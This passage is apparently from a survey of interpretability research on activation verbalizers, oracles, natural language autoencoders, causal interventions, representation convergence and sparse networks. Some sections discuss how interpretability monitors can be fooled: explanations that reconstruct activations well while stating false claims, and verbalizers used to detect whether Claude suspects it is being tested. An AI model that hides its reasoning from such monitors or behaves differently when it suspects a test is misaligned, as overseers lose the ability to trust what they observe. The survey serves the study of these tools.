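| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
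| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method did better than answering from the input text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations, and had a language model answer from the recovered text. In most categories, this did about as well as LIT. A verbalizer can therefore score well by reconstructing the input text and answering from general knowledge.

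To separate the two sources, the researchers invented people and taught a target model their countries, favourite foods and other attributes. LIT identified the country 72 per cent of the time when the attributes matched stereotypes associated with the names, but only 3 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. When they also made up the names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the facts.

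A model may not recall somebody's favourite food just because it reads their name, in which case the activation would contain nothing about food for a verbalizer to read. This objection doesn't apply to the reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful description of the target's activations would have contained none of these facts, but LIT gave the invented answer between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, as each attribute had at most ten possible values, but they all came from the verbalizer, because the target had never learned the facts.

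These results may not apply to natural language autoencoders. LIT receives the activations for a whole passage and a question, which can suggest an answer. Anthropic's verbalizer receives a single activation and no question, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this leaves less room for outside inference.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on questions with known answers, such as questions about instructions given to the target but not to the oracle. An oracle is convenient when a researcher has a particular suspicion, but it can also base a guess on the question itself. With oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a reply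 on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

Comparisons with the text give mixed results. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle predicted the next words of a model's reasoning with an F1 score of 0.38 and the preceding words with a score of 0.45. A language model given the same tokens scored 0.30 and 0.20, so the activations helped. But the post also reports that the oracle was close to chance at predicting which of two answers the model was about to give, scoring 0.55 where guessing gives 0.5. In tests on politically censored facts, the oracle was built from a model that already knew the facts, and it answered more readily when it received no activations.

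An oracle's answer is more trustworthy if the oracle gives it repeatedly. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that had learned to keep a word secret. When an oracle answered in its own words, agreement among twenty answers gave the best estimate of how likely it was to be right. The researchers could check this because they knew the secret words. Where nobody knows the right answer, an oracle could give the same wrong answer every time, and agreement would still be high.

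### Good reconstructions from false text

Reconstruction was supposed to keep natural language autoencoders honest, since a description that bears no relation to the activation should be useless for rebuilding it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee this. The proof is the counterpart, for words, of multiplying a dictionary by a matrix and its inverse. Let V(h) be the verbalizer's explanation and let π be any reversible rule for replacing one text with another, such as swapping "dog" and "cat" everywhere. Apply π to every explanation, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

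ĥ(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = ĥ(V(h))

The reconstructions are all unchanged, but a person who reads the new explanations will believe the model is thinking about cats where the old explanations mentioned dogs.

A verbalizer that starts in ordinary English is unlikely to swap its words so neatly, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that something similar can happen in practice. The paper describes several autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the summaries Claude wrote for the initial stage. In one version, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the statement in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because the explanations had a length limit and a sentence that never varied gave the reconstructor no information. Training can therefore remove parts of the initial vocabulary that waste space.

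Training did not remove false claims. In another version, the researchers asked Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false. The finished autoencoder explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for the normal one, although only 0.7 per cent of its claims were plausible. In the normal version, 7.6 per cent of claims were plausible, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

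The false explanations were still partly useful because they usually quoted the last token correctly and stayed close to the subject of the text. A version whose initial summaries described only the end of the text reached 0.67, so a small part of an explanation can account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. The experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual training text, and the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible claims. But that verbalizer also reconstructs less accurately, at 0.61, which is further evidence that more plausible explanations don't always produce more accurate reconstructions.

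In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish identifying an activation from explaining it. A text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï tested this distinction on real conversations. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation and false ones that changed one or two claims. Various judges then ranked the accounts, with scores running from 0, the result with shuffled evidence, to 100, a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, judges scored 58 to 74 at matching accounts to conversations. When judging which account of a conversation was true, a language model reading the explanations scored only 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma. It scored 92 to 100 when it read the conversations instead.

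Hu and Greenblatt showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 some mathematics problems, but not the activations, and had it invent explanations in the verbalizer's style. A single invented explanation usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real one, but the best of ten did equally well. Choosing the best of ten requires the true activation, so the comparison slightly favors guessing. Even so, it shows little in the real explanations that a good guess about the problem could not supply.

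### Facts that the text does not settle

For a given model, the input text determines the activation. Denamganaï proves that an explanation of the activation therefore can't contain more information about any fact the text settles than the text itself does. Verbalizers are most useful for facts about the model that a reader couldn't work out from the text, such as what the model would have done with a different prompt.

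In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of facts about how prompt edits affect models' behaviour by making the edits and running the models again. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The verbalizer's text almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

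Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four cases in which Anthropic had used the method to explain a model's behaviour, including one where Claude answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. They think the tools may still be useful when training has planted a strange motive in a model, as in the audit of Haiku 3.5, because the explanation may mention a concept that nothing in the conversation suggests, and an auditor can notice it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in the explanation.

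The best evidence that verbalizers read something from activations comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Its activations seem to contain information that it cannot report when asked. Alternatively, training may have made the verbalizer better than the original Qwen at inferring such things from whatever text it recovers from them. The text did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

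Improving the reconstruction further did not reliably raise test scores. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but those for historical period and mathematical methods later fell while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers also rewarded true claims directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the explanations more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vaguer.

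### Telling reading from guessing

An explanation depends on both the activation and the information already in the verbalizer. To tell which is the source of a claim, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

Bazzani and Mossing ran ordinary web documents through Qwen, added a direction for one of 58 concepts to its activations, and checked whether the verbalizer mentioned the concept. The documents gave no reason to mention it, so a mention is evidence that the verbalizer was reading the activation. The verbalizers improved at this for most of their training. But the added direction was as large as a typical activation at that layer, and a verbalizer that detects such a strong signal may miss the weaker ones that matter in an audit.

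The opposite test is to give the same activation to verbalizers with different knowledge. Claims that come from the activation should survive the change, and claims that come from a verbalizer's memory should disappear. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind with invented people, and many of the verbalizer's answers failed it.

If a verbalizer's explanation doesn't mention a concept, the model may still have it. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint and again without it, to find out when the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could recover this from the activation, but the verbalizer's explanations never mentioned the hint.

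These checks matter most where nobody can observe the truth. Anthropic uses verbalizers to detect whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. Their explanations suggested this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations examined. The rate also tended to fall when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. We would expect both results if the verbalizer were reading Claude's suspicion, but also if it were recovering the prompt and guessing, since it would then mention testing more often for prompts that look like tests. Comparing these rates with guesses made from the prompts alone would show how much of the difference the activations account for.

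## Evidence that a concept belongs to the model

If a tool's prior can produce readable concepts by itself, evidence that a concept belongs to the model must be something the prior would not have produced. Researchers can intervene on the concept and test whether the model's behaviour changes as they would predict, or check whether a separately trained model has the same concept. They can also look for concepts that they did not expect, or that nobody had before.

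### Swapping a value between two runs

The most exact causal test is the interchange intervention. Researchers propose an algorithm the network might follow, with a named intermediate value. They run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the activation that supposedly carries this value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

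Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. On the input 1, 2, 3, S is 3 and the answer is 6. On the input 4, 5, 9, S is 9 and the answer is 18. If we copy the part of the network thought to carry S from the second run into the first, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. A network that answers 12 passes the test for this pair. If the copied part carried b + c instead, the answer would be 1 + 14 = 15.

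Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer. This test is more demanding than a probe because the hypothesis has to predict an answer that neither input would normally produce. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied this test to networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another.

The value may lie along a direction that mixes many neurons, so researchers also need a way to find that direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space. Training adjusts the rotation until swapping values along the new axes produces the answers the algorithm predicts. Because the method searches for a direction that passes this test, its success is harder to interpret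 as evidence that the concept belongs to the model.

### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can give the right answer by a route the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x. Its hidden layer holds the three numbers (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is x. The third number carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, because it is multiplied by 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

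The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. To patch along v, researchers add (p′ − p)·v to the activation, where p and p′ are the scores along v in the first and second runs. For the inputs 1 and 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), with scores of 1/√2 and 5/√2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first activation, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the patch didn't change the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. The difference between the runs came from the disconnected number and affected the output through the dormant one.

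Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John hands some milk to. It predicts "Mary", and earlier work had found that it does so partly by passing on the position of the repeated name, "John". Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this position in two places, an MLP and the residual stream. The MLP is a block within a layer that processes each token separately, and the earlier work had given this one no significant role. The residual stream is where every layer adds its result. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 per cent removes the preference, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

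| What the researchers patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The MLP's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that the next step ignores, and replacing the whole activation does not produce that effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common in MLPs because the next step ignores at least 2,304 of the activation's 3,072 dimensions. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect, and they accept it as genuine.

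### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check for an illusion also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, the direction for the third number is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction looks illusory.

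That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along the subspace the remainder spans requires rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. But the remainder of the illusory direction points the same way and also gives 5, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of the third number.

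Wu and colleagues argue more generally in their reply that inputs cause variation in directions the next step ignores, so a genuine representation may extend into those directions too. They also interpret the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything. If a patch lowers the probability a model gives the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it halves the model's preference for that name without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this size could together switch the answer.

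The two groups agree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got accuracies of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. A spurious direction that often passed the test would give a sceptic a stronger case.

### Gender made to control a verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B for a variable that would make masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent model has no use for this rule, because English verbs agree with the number of their subject and not with its gender. Rotations gave weak and inconsistent results, but with a slightly more flexible linear map the researchers found a variable that strongly controlled the verb.

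The map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by gender and one that makes a plural verb more likely. The researchers prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the gap between the two groups of inputs along the first direction is large enough relative to the spread within each group. The gender direction may have a use elsewhere in the model, unlike the disconnected direction in the copying network.

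Misleading evidence for a concept is more worrying when the concept sounds plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and some researchers had suggested that it computes whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry signal in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" signal from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A flexible linear map found a variable that had this effect. But deleting the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss. However, researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which suggests that the map had linked the signal to whatever change they asked for.

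They also propose catching such cases by checking where the model's activations normally lie. For ordinary number agreement, activations for singular subjects lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and those for plural subjects lie in the region that produces plural verbs. In the gender case, activations for both genders lie where the verb stays singular, and the direction that separates the genders is perpendicular to the one that changes the verb.

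### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a flexible map, a test can accept explanations that contradict one another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation on XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these two methods use different intermediate concepts.

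In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logical operations. The researchers also used interchange interventions to test two algorithms and found 159 perfectly accurate ways to match one or the other to the neurons, including some for each.

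As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for matched algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

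Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have several perfect explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions, and an engineer who wants to control a network can use any explanation that works. But an explanation that works isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the network has the concept "both", because some of the perfect explanations include it and others don't.

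It is less clear how far the result extends to language models, where nobody can check every circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) instead tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The answer to one question was Scar, reached from *The Lion King* through Simba. When Yavuz copied in the 12 neurons' values from a question about the film's main character, the model preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Across three small models, copying the full group's values changed the preferred answer for 28 of 32 such questions, and random groups never did. For 17 of the 28, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. Such pairs were more common when the model's original preference was weaker.

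If different circuits do the same job, the choice of neurons is arbitrary, but the description of the job may still be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

### When the map does the computing

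Distributed alignment search originally allowed only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between the network and the algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, with perfect accuracy, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as strings of text can.
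- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- Some activation at each layer produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The second and third assumptions show how this can happen. Since every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can in effect identify the input and compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, using the activation only as a code for the input. After the swap, it can map to an activation that produces the required answer.

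The researchers confirmed this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm's variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. Random networks can therefore score highly on this causal test, as they did on labels. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With rotations, accuracy tracked the model's learning much more closely.

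The flexible maps failed on sentences with names that were not in their training data. A map that had found the model's own variable for the order of names should have worked for new names, so this failure is a strong sign of memorisation. An ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

### What a causal test assumes

A causal test therefore needs a limit on how researchers may match the network to the algorithm, and this limit is a prior like the ones built into probes and autoencoders. One reason to choose rotations, which are linear, is that nobody has yet found a non-linearly represented variable that affects a pretrained language model's output, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). But such variables would be hard to find with linear tools. Sutter and colleagues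 lean towards the linear assumption because their results with rotations tracked training, but they admit that they can't justify it formally.

The test also assumes that the network works normally after the swap. The copying network did not, because the swap moved the dormant number away from 0, its value on every input. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching, distributed alignment search and the copies made by autoencoders commonly move activations out of their normal range. Some of these departures are harmless, so their size alone does not show whether a result is spurious.

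The result of an experiment can also depend on what the neurons' values are replaced with. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions, which suggested that these were neurons for capitals. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information specific to Paris.

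These assumptions can be checked, and a hypothesis can fail. For instance, researchers using rotations found no usable carry variable in Llama. A concept has good causal support if researchers can find it with a map restricted in advance, if it predicts the effects of swaps on new kinds of input, and if the same procedure fails on a random network. Even then, researchers have to try rival algorithms before they can say which concept the test supports, as the XOR networks show.

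### Do models converge?

A concept that appears in many separately trained models is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim of this kind, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

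"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures convergence between vision and language models using pictures with captions. For each picture and its caption, it compares the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to the picture with the ten captions that a language model places closest to the caption. If three of those pictures belong with three of those captions, the score is 0.3. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, although they were trained only on text. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

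Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. They also acknowledge that a model trained on touch, for example, need not represent everything that a vision model does, because touch conveys shape but not colour.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured how much similarity these comparisons find by chance, by shuffling the pairs so that each picture went with the wrong caption. For measures that compare the whole arrangement at once, the chance score is roughly d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations of 100 dimensions would score about 0.1, and wider ones would score more. Deeper models also score higher by chance, because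 researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

After correction for both effects, the convergence in whole-arrangement measures largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours survived, since its chance score is only k/(n − 1), or 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs. Agreement about the exact distances between neighbours did not. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between a model's ability and its agreement with other models is limited to the neighbour measure. So different models represent the same things as similar, but the evidence that they share a single representation of the world is much weaker than it first seemed.

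Even perfect agreement of this kind would not identify a concept. Huh and colleagues compute similarity from dot products between activations, and rotating all the activations together leaves every dot product the same. A rotation can therefore move the directions for "legal text" and "French" to two directions without names and leave the agreement between models unchanged. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection: measures based on how representations vary together can't show whether a state represents one thing or a wider class that includes it, which is Räz's problem with planes and shiny tubes.

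Some evidence of agreement between models concerns individual neurons. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. These neurons are part of the networks themselves, so the agreement doesn't depend on directions found with an autoencoder.

### Natural abstractions

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, models and people might share particular concepts because the world itself makes some summaries useful to almost any system that learns to predict it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of this hypothesis for two ideal agents that make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables.

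A hidden variable is a natural latent if separate parts of the data are independent once we know its value, and if each part alone is enough to work out that value. The bias of a coin nearly meets both conditions for two long runs of tosses. If we know the bias, the first run doesn't help us predict the second, and either run is enough to estimate the bias.

Suppose one agent has a natural latent N, and the other has a variable M that also makes the two parts of the data independent. We can work out N from either part alone. Given M, the two parts are independent, so the two results must be independent too. But the results are always equal, and independent quantities can only be always equal if neither of them varies. M therefore determines N, and the second agent can translate the first agent's concept into its own terms. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately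 when the conditions do, and that without further constraints no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

The theorem explains how a concept could belong to both a person and a model without either imposing it. It doesn't show that "legal text" or "Golden Gate Bridge" is such a concept. It also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions, but people and language models don't.

### Where agreement can come from

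Agreement might reflect the structure of the world, but models also share training data. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so pictures and captions may agree partly because both record what people find worth noticing. In Huh and colleagues' study, the vision models trained on captioned pictures agreed most with language models, and their agreement fell after further training to classify pictures. What a model is trained on therefore affects how much it agrees with other models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the platonic explanation, partly because the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation that models could converge on.

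Using the same tool can also create agreement, as when two autoencoders both produce a "blue square" unit, or hide it, as when different seeds produce different units. Comparing tools with different priors helps with this problem, and comparing models trained on different data helps when the agreement might come from shared training data. A model that learned nothing from people would be an even better comparison.

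### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero comes close to being a clear case of a model with its own concepts. It mastered chess by playing only against itself, so it could not have picked up its concepts from human games or writing about chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to extract concepts from AlphaZero and looked for ones that go beyond what chess players already know. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

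The AlphaZero result is hard to explain as a product of labels that people supplied. Nobody had labels for these concepts, and a random direction in AlphaZero's activations would be unlikely to select positions from which an expert can learn something new. Testing the concepts with grandmasters also provides a check that does not depend on a language model's rating of a label.

Only four players took part, and they may have improved simply by practising that kind of puzzle. To rule this out, researchers would compare them with grandmasters who had studied equally hard positions chosen without the concept. The improvement shows that the positions have something in common that people can learn, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the extracted concept to choose its moves. Showing that would require an intervention. This kind of study also can't confirm concepts that people are unable to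 learn, and AlphaZero may use some of these.

### Answers that nobody specified

Surprises from language models are usually milder. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, but by "unknown" they mean that the researcher couldn't have named the concept that answers a particular question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, someone who wants to know why people click on some headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts clicks.

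They use this distinction to explain some disappointing results. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's units did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another, with 500 concepts, simpler methods were better at both detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. In all these tasks the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. An autoencoder's copy of an activation can't contain more information than the original, so it helps little when a labelled example of the concept is available.

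In their best example of discovery, an autoencoder turns headlines into a long list of candidate concepts, and the researchers keep those that predict how many people will click, a result measured outside the model. A similar study looked for concepts in US Congress speeches that predict the speaker's party. One unit responded to criticism of Congress for failing to act, in passages as different as "There is no action whatsoever in this bill" and a warning that evil triumphs when good men do nothing. These passages share an attitude but few words, and a researcher with a list of political topics might never have thought to look for that attitude.

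The clicks and party labels don't depend on the autoencoder's prior, so a concept that predicts them in new texts is unlikely to be an artifact of the autoencoder. But this is evidence about the headlines and speeches, and the language model that supplied the activations may represent the concept without using it, as it may with parts of speech that a probe can read.

Better evidence for claims about the model itself comes from a study of Claude, also cited by Peng and colleagues, in which researchers examined what the model represents after writing the first line of a poem. One of the units active at that point stood for "rabbit", a word the model had not yet written but would use as a rhyme. The researchers had not told the autoencoder to look for planned rhymes. The finding also predicted what an intervention should do, and later edits from "rabbit" to "mouse" confirmed the prediction.

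A language model or a person still had to label each of these discoveries, and a new concept would probably get a poor label or none. Researchers who discard units with low label scores may be discarding such concepts. The chess study avoided this problem by teaching concepts through examples. Researchers could do the same with a language model's unlabelled units by showing people texts that activate a unit and testing whether they can learn to recognize new texts that activate it.

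## Training networks toward simpler units

Developers can also train a network in a way that makes it easier to interpret. The mildest method favours a simple structure, such as neurons that each respond to one thing or have few connections, but leaves training to determine which concepts the neurons represent. If this pressure simplifies the network's computation, the result is formation. It would be display if only the part people inspect became simpler while the rest of the computation stayed tangled.

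### Neurons that compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic by changing one step in the MLP blocks of a transformer. Each neuron there computes a number from its inputs, and an activation function turns that number into the neuron's output. The usual functions treat every neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

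SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The fraction after xᵢ is called the softmax. The fractions for all n neurons add up to 1, and the exponential gives most of that total to the largest numbers.

Suppose a block has eight neurons. A feature that puts 4 on one neuron and 0 on the rest comes out at about 3.5. A feature that puts 2 on each of four neurons and 0 on the rest starts with the same length, since √(4 × 2²) = 4, but each of the four comes out at 0.44, and the length falls to about 0.9. Features keep more of their strength on single neurons, so training favors putting them there.

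To test this, the researchers examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of the ordinary models' neurons were interpretable, compared with about 60 per cent of the SoLU models'. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the share was 33 per cent for the ordinary version and only 42 per cent for the SoLU version.

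### How normalisation lets other features through

With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation, so multiplying the whole list by a positive constant does not change the output.

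LayerNorm undoes much of the competition. In the example, SoLU shrinks (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0, 0, 0, 0), but LayerNorm turns either list into (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). The spread-out feature looks faint before LayerNorm, where the researchers read the neurons, but it reaches the next step at full strength.

The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron, so LayerNorm cancels it completely:

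LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

Dividing by the denominator changes the activations people inspect but not the model's behaviour. The exponential does affect behaviour by favouring large values, so a feature on a single neuron dominates one spread across several neurons when both are present.

One of the researchers looked for hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples and found that the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and he knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read and others harder, and that anyone who looked only at the easily read neurons could wrongly believe they had seen everything. They later lost confidence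 in their measure too, because it covers only strong activations, which are the ones SoLU makes easier to read.

Some of the tidy neurons affect the output, which is evidence of formation. In a one-layer model, the researchers could calculate each neuron's effect on the next token directly, and a neuron that was active on base64 text raised the probability of further random-looking strings. But the share of neurons that people can name doesn't show how much of the computation depends on the other features, so the overall result could be a mixture of formation and display. Anthropic's researchers went on to study sparse autoencoders instead.

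A 2026 model, described in *Sparse Transformer*, avoids the problem with LayerNorm by applying the TopK rule to the neurons in each MLP. Only 8 of 8,192 stay active, and rescaling can't reactivate the others because they are set to zero. Labels written by a language model predicted the neurons' activity with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for an ordinary network of the same width. *Sparse Transformer* also tested whether the model used these neurons. Given a story in which hungry Jack looks for something to do, the model normally predicts "eat". Forcing a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. The model is tiny, though, with five layers trained on simple children's stories.

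### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

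The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it alone by pruning nodes from the network. A node is a neuron or another single number that a layer reads or writes. They removed a node by freezing it at its average value over the training text, so that it carried no information about the input. An optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

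They compared these circuits with those of a dense model (an ordinary model, with almost no zero weights) that predicted its training text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It relies on an attention head, the part of a transformer that lets a token take in information from earlier ones. Each earlier token supplies a key and a value. The head compares each key with a query from the current token and copies more of the values whose keys match better.

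1. When the string opens, one neuron in the first MLP becomes active for either kind of quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, the head uses the first neuron's output as the key, so it attends to the opening mark.
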